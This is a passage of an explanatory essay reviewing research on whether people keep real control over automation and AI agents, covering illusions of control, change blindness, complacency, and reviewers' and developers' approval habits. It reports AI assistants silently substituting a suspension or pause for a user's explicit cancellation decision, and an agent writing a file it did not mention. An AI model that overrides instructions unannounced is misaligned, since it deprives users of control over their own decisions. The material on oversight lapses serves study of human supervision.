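If the critics are right, the time estimates from the flight task may mean only that participants saw a weaker link between the command and its outcome. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* similarly concludes from these estimates that automation changes how people perceive the causes of events, as well as how much they credit themselves. The most automated setting is also hard to compare with the others, because participants had no button press to time from and used a light and a sound instead.

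The direct ratings don't depend on this dispute, and they were accurate. But participants could see exactly which steps the computer had taken over. The experiment therefore suggests that people judge their share of the work well when they can see how it is divided. It can't show how they would judge automation that a supplier had switched on without telling them.

### Getting the expected result

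Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) showed that people can act as if they control pure chance. In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When later asked what price they would sell for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket didn't change its odds of winning. Langer argued that people behave as though skill matters in a game of chance when it has features of games of skill, such as choice, competition and familiarity. The prices alone don't prove this, since people may have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket they had picked themselves.

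Choice also affects the sense of agency directly. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives, and the least when they had only one. More alternatives give a person more control only if those alternatives lead to different results.

Pedestrian crossings and lifts can have buttons that do nothing, which designers justify as a harmless way to give people a sense of control. A pedestrian presses the button, and after a while the lights change, as she wanted. She would have to wait without pressing it to find out that the lights change anyway.

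Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) borrowed Langer's title, *The Illusion of Control*, for an interview study and an online study of social media feeds. They found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a feed didn't match what people expected from a setting, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random. They should have taken the mismatch as a sign that the control was fake, but many explained it away.

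The original effect was large, at about one point on a seven-point scale for a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. A larger experiment, reported in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the data were compatible with no difference.

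One likely reason for the gap is the earlier experiment's design. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider may have been useful, because moving it brought up posts that people couldn't otherwise see. In the newer experiment, people could keep scrolling until the minute ran out, so a fake slider gave them little extra.

Fewer than a third of those with a slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimated that using the placebo raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and that this feeling made people slightly more satisfied. People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the statistical adjustments missed. The illusion seems real but small, at least for a minute of browsing with nothing at stake.

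### Being able to stop it

People who leave a machine alone may still feel in control because they could step in. Hsu and colleagues looked for this in a follow-up analysis of 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. Those who had a slider for changing the feed tended to feel more in control even if they never touched it, though they were no more satisfied. The main experiment found no such effect, so the evidence is mixed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that participants may have understood the question about control in two ways. Those who ignored the slider may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had.

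Being able to intervene protects people only if they notice a reason to do so. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested this with 360 US adults in a simulated investment. Each participant first worked with a scripted AI assistant on a letter recommending a start-up, then decided to withdraw the money and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Nothing marked the change, but participants could see the whole letter on the screen and could send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

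Forty-five of the 60 sent the suspension letter, seven sent one cancelling the investment, and eight sent nothing. When the assistant wrote what participants asked for, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation. On average, people whose letter had been swapped were no more likely than those participants to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds. In other groups, the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked permission to comment on it. Participants in those groups noticed, and many sent nothing, but every letter they sent carried out their instruction.

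Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted suspension. The other 11 said they wanted to cancel, although they had just sent a letter without a request to cancel. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and agreed with it. Many participants were also undecided at the start, since 26 of the 60 with the compliant assistant ended up preferring suspension too. None of the participants had their own money at risk, and people might read a real letter more carefully.

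The substitution was plausible. In a separate test, Yang had six AI models help a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote an email announcing a pause or delay instead.

### When a system does more than people expect

In the lottery and slider experiments, people credited themselves with influence they didn't have. People can also fail to realise that a machine is acting until they see the results. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, known as automation surprise, in airline cockpits, where pilots were confused when automation acted correctly but unexpectedly.

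Confusion about who is in control often involves modes. An autopilot's mode determines the rules it follows for height, speed or direction, and the mode can change without a new command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who remembers her last command may then expect the aircraft to do something different from what it does. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods treated this as a problem of keeping track of what the automation is doing. A pilot who is surprised learns that she was mistaken, but if neither the display nor the aircraft's movement draws her attention to the unexpected behavior, she may go on believing that she knows what the automation is doing.

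AI agents can surprise people in more ways because they use many different tools. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. None of the students had used it before. The tasks were to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission, using invented files and a test email account. After each task, students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

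| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In their written comments, all 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". People accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had asked before acting. They distinguish this from "automation surprise", in which people don't understand what the system did or why.

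The agent had been told to draft and send an email, so it hadn't exceeded its instructions. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The students apparently believed they were in control because they expected another chance to stop the agent. They learned there wasn't one only after it had sent the email.

Pochampally and colleagues think students reacted so strongly because people can't take back an email once someone has received it. The ratings fit that explanation, but the email task also had the lowest success score, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. Only one task involved sending anything, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the possible causes.

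The schedule task produced something closer to automation surprise. The agent gave an answer but also saved a file in the student's folder, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the extra file. The file was harmless and even useful, but the eight hadn't known that planning a schedule would involve writing to their disk. The other 12 may have expected the file, thought it unimportant or never noticed it, and their comments don't show which.

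### How much control Americans feel they have

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025), 57% of US adults said they had not too much or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives was 61%, up six points since 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% weren't sure.

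The illusion of control may depend on having a button or setting to use, which would explain why Pew's respondents reported very little influence. Langer's office workers and the Twitter users had something to choose or move, whereas Pew asked about people's lives as a whole, where an employer or a bank may use AI without offering them any setting.

The 57% could well be right about their own lives, since few customers can make a bank stop using software to look for fraud. But the answers also depend on what people recognise as AI. Someone who learns that her spam filter uses AI may feel less in control, although her control hasn't changed.

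People who want more control may still accept help from AI. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily activities, though only 13% would let it help a lot.

### What a log would add

Self-reports can show how much control people feel they have, and that feeling can affect whether they use a system and whether they ask for more say in it. In the flight task, where every step was visible, self-reports were also a good guide to who had done what. When steps are hidden or a control might not work, self-reports need to be checked against other evidence.

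Yang's experiment had such a check. The participants' ratings did not reveal that the assistant had overridden anyone. Yang could see the mismatch only because the experiment also recorded the instruction each person gave, the letter they sent and the decision they later reported. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI agents, a running log that shows users each file the agent touches.

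Suppose the web-shop administrator says that she made last month's important decisions about her servers. A log lists 200 changes. The scaling rule made 150, automatic updates made 30, the agent made 15 and she made five. She also approved 12 of the agent's changes in advance, so she made 2.5% of the changes herself and made or approved 8.5%. Her claim could still be true if one of her five was a move to a new payment company and most of the other 199 added or removed a server for an hour. She can use the log to correct her impression of how much happens without her, but someone still has to judge which changes mattered.

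A useful log would also let people answer more than one of the five questions about control. Many logs record the account that carried out an action. If the agent works through the administrator's account, its repairs may appear under her name, just as emails the students never saw would appear under theirs in a log that recorded only accounts. The log therefore needs to record separately who chose an action and who approved it. It could also record whether the system showed her the action beforehand and how long she had to object.

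Even then, the log doesn't show whether people approved the letters without really checking them. Yang asked about intentions only after the letters had gone out, and so couldn't tell whether the 11 people had noticed the change before sending them.

A log also doesn't show what would have happened if the administrator had acted differently, and the pedestrian at the crossing lacks the same information. To find out, someone has to change the input and compare the results. The administrator could lower the limit on her scaling rule on a quiet day and see whether the number of servers falls. If it doesn't, the setting is a placebo, even if it makes her feel in control.

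## Whether people notice slow change

The web-shop administrator could use a log of last month's changes to see how much of the work she did herself, but she would need an earlier log to see whether she used to do more. The answer would depend on which earlier log she picked. People who compare today only with yesterday can miss a change that would be obvious if they compared today with the starting point.

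### A decline of 3% a month

Suppose a company's systems require 1,000 decisions a month, and at first people make all of them. Each month after that, machines take over 3% of the decisions people still make.

| Months since the start | Decisions people make | Fall since the previous month | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 30 (3%) | 3% |
| 12 | 694 | 21 (3%) | 31% |
| 24 | 481 | 15 (3%) | 52% |
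| 36 | 334 | 10 (3%) | 67% |

If people's share of decisions falls by 3% each month, each month looks much like the last, yet after three years their share is only a third (0.97^36 = 0.33). It drops below half in month 23, which looks like any other month. The monthly fall also shrinks, from 30 decisions per 1,000 to 10, so the decline gets harder to see.

Real figures also fluctuate. If a busy or quiet month can move the count by 10% either way, a 3% fall looks like normal variation. Comparing each month with the first would still reveal the decline within a year, because the count would by then have fallen 31%, about three times the normal fluctuation. For the same reason, engineers who monitor factory processes use charts that add up deviations from a fixed target. In the first three months of this example, people make 30, 59 and 87 fewer decisions than the original 1,000, which gives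 a running total of 176.

The administrator's share of the decisions can fall without the lighter workload she might expect. Suppose she makes 100 decisions every month, which is all of them at first, and the total grows by about 3.1% a month. After three years the total is roughly 300. She still makes 100 of them, so her share is again a third, and machines make the rest.

### Slow changes in plain sight

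Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. Early experiments hid the change behind a brief interruption, such as a blank screen or an eye movement, and researchers assumed that the effect required an interruption. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) reported experiments without the interruption.

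The researchers made 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into another that differed in one way. In some, an object such as a chimney faded in or out, and in others something changed colour. Participants knew something would change and searched for it, then clicked where they thought it had happened. A second group saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. A third group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the researchers might alter. In a preliminary test, nine people saw one photograph replace the other instantly.

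| What changed | Found after an instant swap | Found during a slow change | Found after a blank screen | Guessed from one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| A colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

People missed about a third of the objects and more than two thirds of the colours that changed gradually, but they found nearly all of the same changes when these happened suddenly. Some of their correct clicks were probably lucky guesses, so the true detection rates may be lower. Gradual changes were not clearly harder to notice than changes made during an interruption. With 12 people in each group, the difference for objects could be due to chance, and the difference for colours was only just statistically significant.

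The size of the altered area made no reliable difference either. Anyone who looked at the right spot could see the slow changes, but the changes didn't draw people's attention there. Simons and colleagues speculate that people who watched a slow change expected to see it happen and so didn't memorise the picture, while those who knew a blank was coming made more effort to remember. In a pilot study, one participant decided on her own to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the film ended, and compare what she then saw with what she remembered, instead of comparing each moment with the previous one.

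Few people seem to know that they need such a strategy. *Change blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes studies in which half of the observers missed that two people in a photograph had swapped heads, or that someone else had replaced the person they were talking to. Simons and Ambinder write that most people who haven't heard of these studies might confidently say they would notice. An administrator's confidence that she would spot a gradual change in her own systems is similarly weak evidence that she would.

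### Whether standards erode step by step

People might also notice each change but accept it because it is close to the last one they accepted, so what they consider acceptable shifts with each change. A manager who would never let an AI agent reconfigure a database unsupervised might let it restart a server, then change a setting, then change a larger one.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people are more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation is gradual. Seventy-six people played a part resembling an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of the amount, which they could approve by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by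 about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates, and those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

This result should no longer count as evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors give information about their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a list of replication attempts for studies from that journal, also records one attempt for this paper, which failed. Separately, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* alleges fraud in the data of four articles that Gino co-wrote. Gino has denied fabricating data, and a failed replication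 doesn't show how the original result came about.

Even a sound result would have been hard to interpret as a failure to notice, because someone who knew the estimate was too high could still have approved it for the money. Participants earned 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate and faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them $5, an average loss of 50 cents.

Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether people are more likely to act unethically when the misconduct builds gradually. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so at once than when they had already taken part in minor forms of it. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* summarises research in which people made more unethical choices when the temptations grew gradually. Both concern people's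 own misconduct, whereas a manager who widens an agent's permissions usually does nothing dishonest. It is plausible that people will accept a delegation in small steps that they would refuse if it were proposed all at once, but this research doesn't establish that.

### Categories that widen as examples become rare

A slow change in how common something is can also alter what people count as an example of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to judge whether dots, which ranged from blue to purple, were blue. At first about half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, and this share fell gradually to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Likewise, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical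 requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

If the effect extends to judgements about one's own work, it could hide a decline in human control. Suppose the administrator made 100 substantial decisions a month in her first year and now makes 33. If her idea of a decision has widened to include 67 routine approvals, she will still count 100 and sincerely report that nothing has changed.

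But the same effect could make people more vigilant. When an agent's serious mistakes become rare, its supervisor may start to treat trivial oddities as mistakes and examine them. Categories don't always widen in this way, however. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how experts and novices identify cancerous cells, people usually become less willing to report a target when it is rare, so they tend to miss a larger share of targets. Whether people become more or less willing to report a target can depend on whether they learn after each judgement if they were right. A supervisor of an AI agent seldom gets prompt feedback, and may never learn about a mistake that caused no visible damage.

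### Baselines that shift between generations

All of this assumes that the person who sees the end of a change also saw the beginning, but often they didn't. In a short 1995 article, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses from there. Stocks have fallen further by the time the next generation starts, and that generation takes the lower level as normal.

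Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many species as the youngest did when asked which had once been abundant and were now depleted. On their best day, the oldest had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the youngest. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common. Older fishers have had more years to land a record catch, which would produce part of the difference in best catches even if fish stocks had not changed, but it wouldn't explain why the young knew so little about past abundance.

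Sarah Papworth and colleagues later distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. Young people may never learn what came before them (generational amnesia), or people may forget what they experienced themselves (personal amnesia). Papworth's team also insisted that researchers first establish that the environment really changed, since old people may remember the past as better than it was.

Company staff turn over much faster than generations in a fishing village. If three administrators run the systems in the 3% example for a year each, each sees the number of human decisions fall by 31%, and none sees the full 67% fall. The third starts work when people make fewer than half of the decisions, and may think the company has always operated that way. Unlike a young fisher, though, she may have worked somewhere less automated, and like the newcomers Star and Ruhleder described, she may ask about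 things her colleagues take for granted. She is therefore more likely to notice how much is automated than how much automation has grown.

### Records that make a slow change stand out

A written record can preserve the baseline that people forget, but its form affects how large the change appears. In a 2025 journal article, *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people a graph about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether the local lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that both trends were equally strong.

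People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph didn't remove the difference in perceived impact. In a further experiment with 247 people, real records of lakes and temperatures produced the same pattern.

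Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no records, such as whether a lake froze each winter, create an illusion of sudden change. They showed another 398 people graphs generated from a steady trend and asked whether the data contained a point of marked change. Of those who saw a lake record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model designed to find the most probable turning point produced a similar error. A gradual shift in a temperature curve can pass for ordinary variation between years, but a lake that used to freeze most winters and now seldom does looks as if it switched from one condition to another.

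A yes-or-no record could help an administrator notice gradual automation. A chart of the percentage of decisions that people make might look unremarkable, while a monthly record of whether anyone had repaired a fault without the agent would change from mostly "yes" to mostly "no". But the record could also lead her to conclude that people lost control in a particular month, when they lost it gradually, as in Christiano's gradual scenario, which has no clear moment of failure. Choosing a threshold has the same drawback, since "fewer than half" and "fewer than a quarter" would give different dates for the same decline.

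A more important limit here is that the study showed everyone 80 years of data at once, so it tested how people read a finished record. The temperature group still gave an average rating well above the middle of the scale. People living through a trend have a harder task. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians couldn't detect five-year rises in local temperature, and in which personal beliefs and political affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than actual temperatures did.

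This indifference to gradual warming is called the "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it dies. The story is false, because a healthy frog tries to escape as the water becomes uncomfortable. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the heated water, while intact ones tried to get out. Frogs can feel heat directly, but people cannot directly sense what share of decisions software makes.

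### From pictures and weather to one's own systems

None of these experiments varied how quickly a machine took over someone's work. They used photographs, jars of pennies, coloured dots and graphs of the weather. In Berberian and colleagues' flight task, a computer did take over more of the participants' work, but only in a few distinct settings, and participants could see how the work was divided in each. Whether people who run automated systems fail to notice slow automation therefore has to be inferred, and there are reasons to expect the effect to be either weaker or stronger for them.

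Much automation arrives suddenly. The administrator added scheduled backups, scaling rules and an AI agent on particular days, and she probably remembers installing most of them. Each installation resembles the instant swap of photographs, which people nearly always notice. The amount each system does can then grow slowly. The scaling rule handles more changes as traffic rises, and the agent takes on more kinds of repair as she extends its permissions. The research on slow change applies better to this growth than to the installations.

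Operators also keep records that few people keep of their everyday surroundings. They can use change logs, invoices and repair tickets to make the comparison that the woman in the pilot study had to make from memory. They may also notice changes in their work, such as a month without a call in the middle of the night, but mainly when automation removes work they used to do. If it takes on new work instead, as in the example with 100 decisions a month, they see no change in their own work.

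Even accurate records reveal a slow change only if they go back far enough. Suppose the administrator's logging service deletes entries after 90 days. If human decisions fall by 3% a month, the largest fall she could find in her logs is about 9%, even after the total fall has reached two thirds. A screen that displays the past 30 days would show her an even smaller fall.

She also has a harder task than the people who watched the dissolving photographs. They knew that exactly one thing would change within 12 seconds, and they only had to look for it. In the shop, many things change at once over the years, some of them perhaps through a supplier's update, and nobody has told her to look for this change. If the automation works, the shop stays open and customers don't complain, so she has little reason to start looking.

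On balance, the gaps in operators' records seem a better reason for concern than the laboratory results. Even with perfect attention, an operator would miss the decline if her logs began last quarter. With a chart that went back to the first month, she could find it in a minute even if she had not been paying attention.

Researchers could test the effect of pace by having two groups of operators run the same simulated service until software makes 80% of the decisions. The change would happen in one step for the first group and over 20 sessions for the second. Each operator would then estimate what share of the decisions she still made, and the researchers would compare her estimate with the log. If slow change is harder to notice, the second group should overestimate its share by more. A third group could go through the same slow change but also see a chart of its share since the first session.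 Comparing its estimates with the second group's would show how much a fixed starting point reduces the error.

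## Whether people check less as they delegate more

A chart of an operator's share of the decisions shows how much work she has handed over to a machine, but not whether she still checks it. Checking less can be appropriate if the machine seldom fails, but most researchers who study real work know how often people check the machine but not how often it is wrong.

### Missed faults in a flight simulation

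In a laboratory, researchers can set the automation's error rate. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

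After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. The constant routine handled either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, leaving 2 or 7 for the person. After the fourth block, people with the variable routine caught more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

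Reasonable trust doesn't explain this well. A routine that misses seven malfunctions out of 16 needs much closer watching than one that misses two, yet the two halves of the constant group did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but people clearly did not watch the worse routine much more closely to make up for its misses.

When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. In the early version, the researchers also told participants to focus on the steering and the fuel, although they warned them that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Those instructions may have made the lapse in monitoring worse, but they resemble ordinary working conditions, since the web-shop administrator also automates a task so that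 she can attend to something else.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected automation complacency with automation bias. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when the administrator assumes all is well because her alert sorter is silent. Or she may follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when she restarts a server on her AI agent's recommendation although the log indicates a full disk. They traced both complacency and bias largely to how people divide their attention. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent them.

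Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone who has three things to watch and divides her time sensibly will sometimes be looking at one when another fails. To show that she is complacent, researchers have to compare how often she looks with how often she should, and few studies of real work allow that comparison.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

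Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for declining scrutiny on GitHub, where programmers, and now AI agents, propose changes to shared code as "pull requests". A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months in 2025 and together wrote 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and pooled the results.

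| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

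Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, they may have had too much work, or they may have stopped looking properly after many uneventful reviews (habituation). The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time could be waiting rather than reading.

They favour habituation as the explanation, probably under a growing workload. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as thoroughly as before. But comments are a poor measure of how carefully someone inspects code. A reviewer who reads every line of a good pull request may have nothing to write, so better code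 would raise approvals and reduce comments even if everyone read as carefully as ever.

Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Agents also didn't start submitting smaller pull requests, which might have been easier to approve.

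The agents may also have improved, which is harder to rule out. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better. But the two increase together for any one reviewer, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate their effects. Approvals rose clearly only for GitHub Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points. The estimates for the other three agents were compatible with no change.

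The study is therefore good evidence that many people approve a larger share of an agent's code as they review more of it, but only weak evidence that they approve more bad code.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked permission for each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures cover only manual approval, which is one of several ways to supervise an agent.

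Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91 in 100 turns run uninterrupted. When an agent doesn't keep stopping for permission, each turn also gives people more chances to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if people watched no more closely.

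Some interruptions don't catch mistakes, either. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is looking at it, but isn't necessarily checking whether its actions are safe.

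Experienced users may also have wanted more automation from the start, because they were heavy users. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the original setting pushed beginners towards approving each action.

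Figures from Anthropic's own staff fit appropriate reliance better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But among the company's outside customers, people were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes would be harder to spot. Anthropic estimates that people had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

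### What developers say they approve

People may carefully check the code an agent writes but overlook what the agent does while writing it. An agent can run a command that deletes a database or exposes a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how they check both the code and the agent's actions (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

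Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type was much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers evidently distinguish somewhat between more and less dangerous requests.

Developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line approved four types of action more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that this comparison gives people something concrete to check.

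In 48 of 77 comparisons from the survey, each covering one type of work and one type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed that they made up for this with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could reach. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues still found this difference after accounting for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical,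 medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

Because these are people's own descriptions of their habits at one point in time, Wu and colleagues can't show that anyone's checking declined, or that delegating more caused people to check less. They also point out that approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. Some people who approve quickly may instead be watching the agent work, as 57% of respondents said they did.

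### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company measured this kind of checking. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

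The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Early in the session, about 83% of testers already approved the command, so they would have let most of the dangerous commands through even if they had all stayed as attentive as they were at the start. Habituation during the session seems to explain only the smaller part of the failure, though some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software.

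Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared or how many testers had seen 50 prompts. If people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them, and the figures would exaggerate how much each person's attention declined.

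The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, where a destroyed file would not matter to them. A developer who might lose her own work has more reason to read the commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and that usually makes people more careful. So the 13.6% is an uncertain estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands on their own machines.

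Anthropic also had a reason to publicise a low number. It was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six of the 116 it allowed, and neither stopped the other 110. The gap is too wide for the company's interest in the result to explain, but a fairer comparison would also have included people who were protecting something they cared about.

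### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. But the figure is also compatible with perfect checking. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and only 30 should be rejected, a user who judges every request correctly will approve 97% of them.

| Harmful requests among the 1,000 | Harmful requests approved if she rejects as many as she can | Approved if she rejects at random | Approved if she rejects only harmless requests |
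|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | About 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | About 29 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | About 97 | 100 |

If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who clicks without reading and happens to refuse 30. If 100 are harmful, a 97% approval rate proves that something has gone wrong, because at least 70 harmful requests were approved. Judging a reviewer by approval rate therefore requires knowing what share of requests is harmful, and usually also which requests the reviewer refused.

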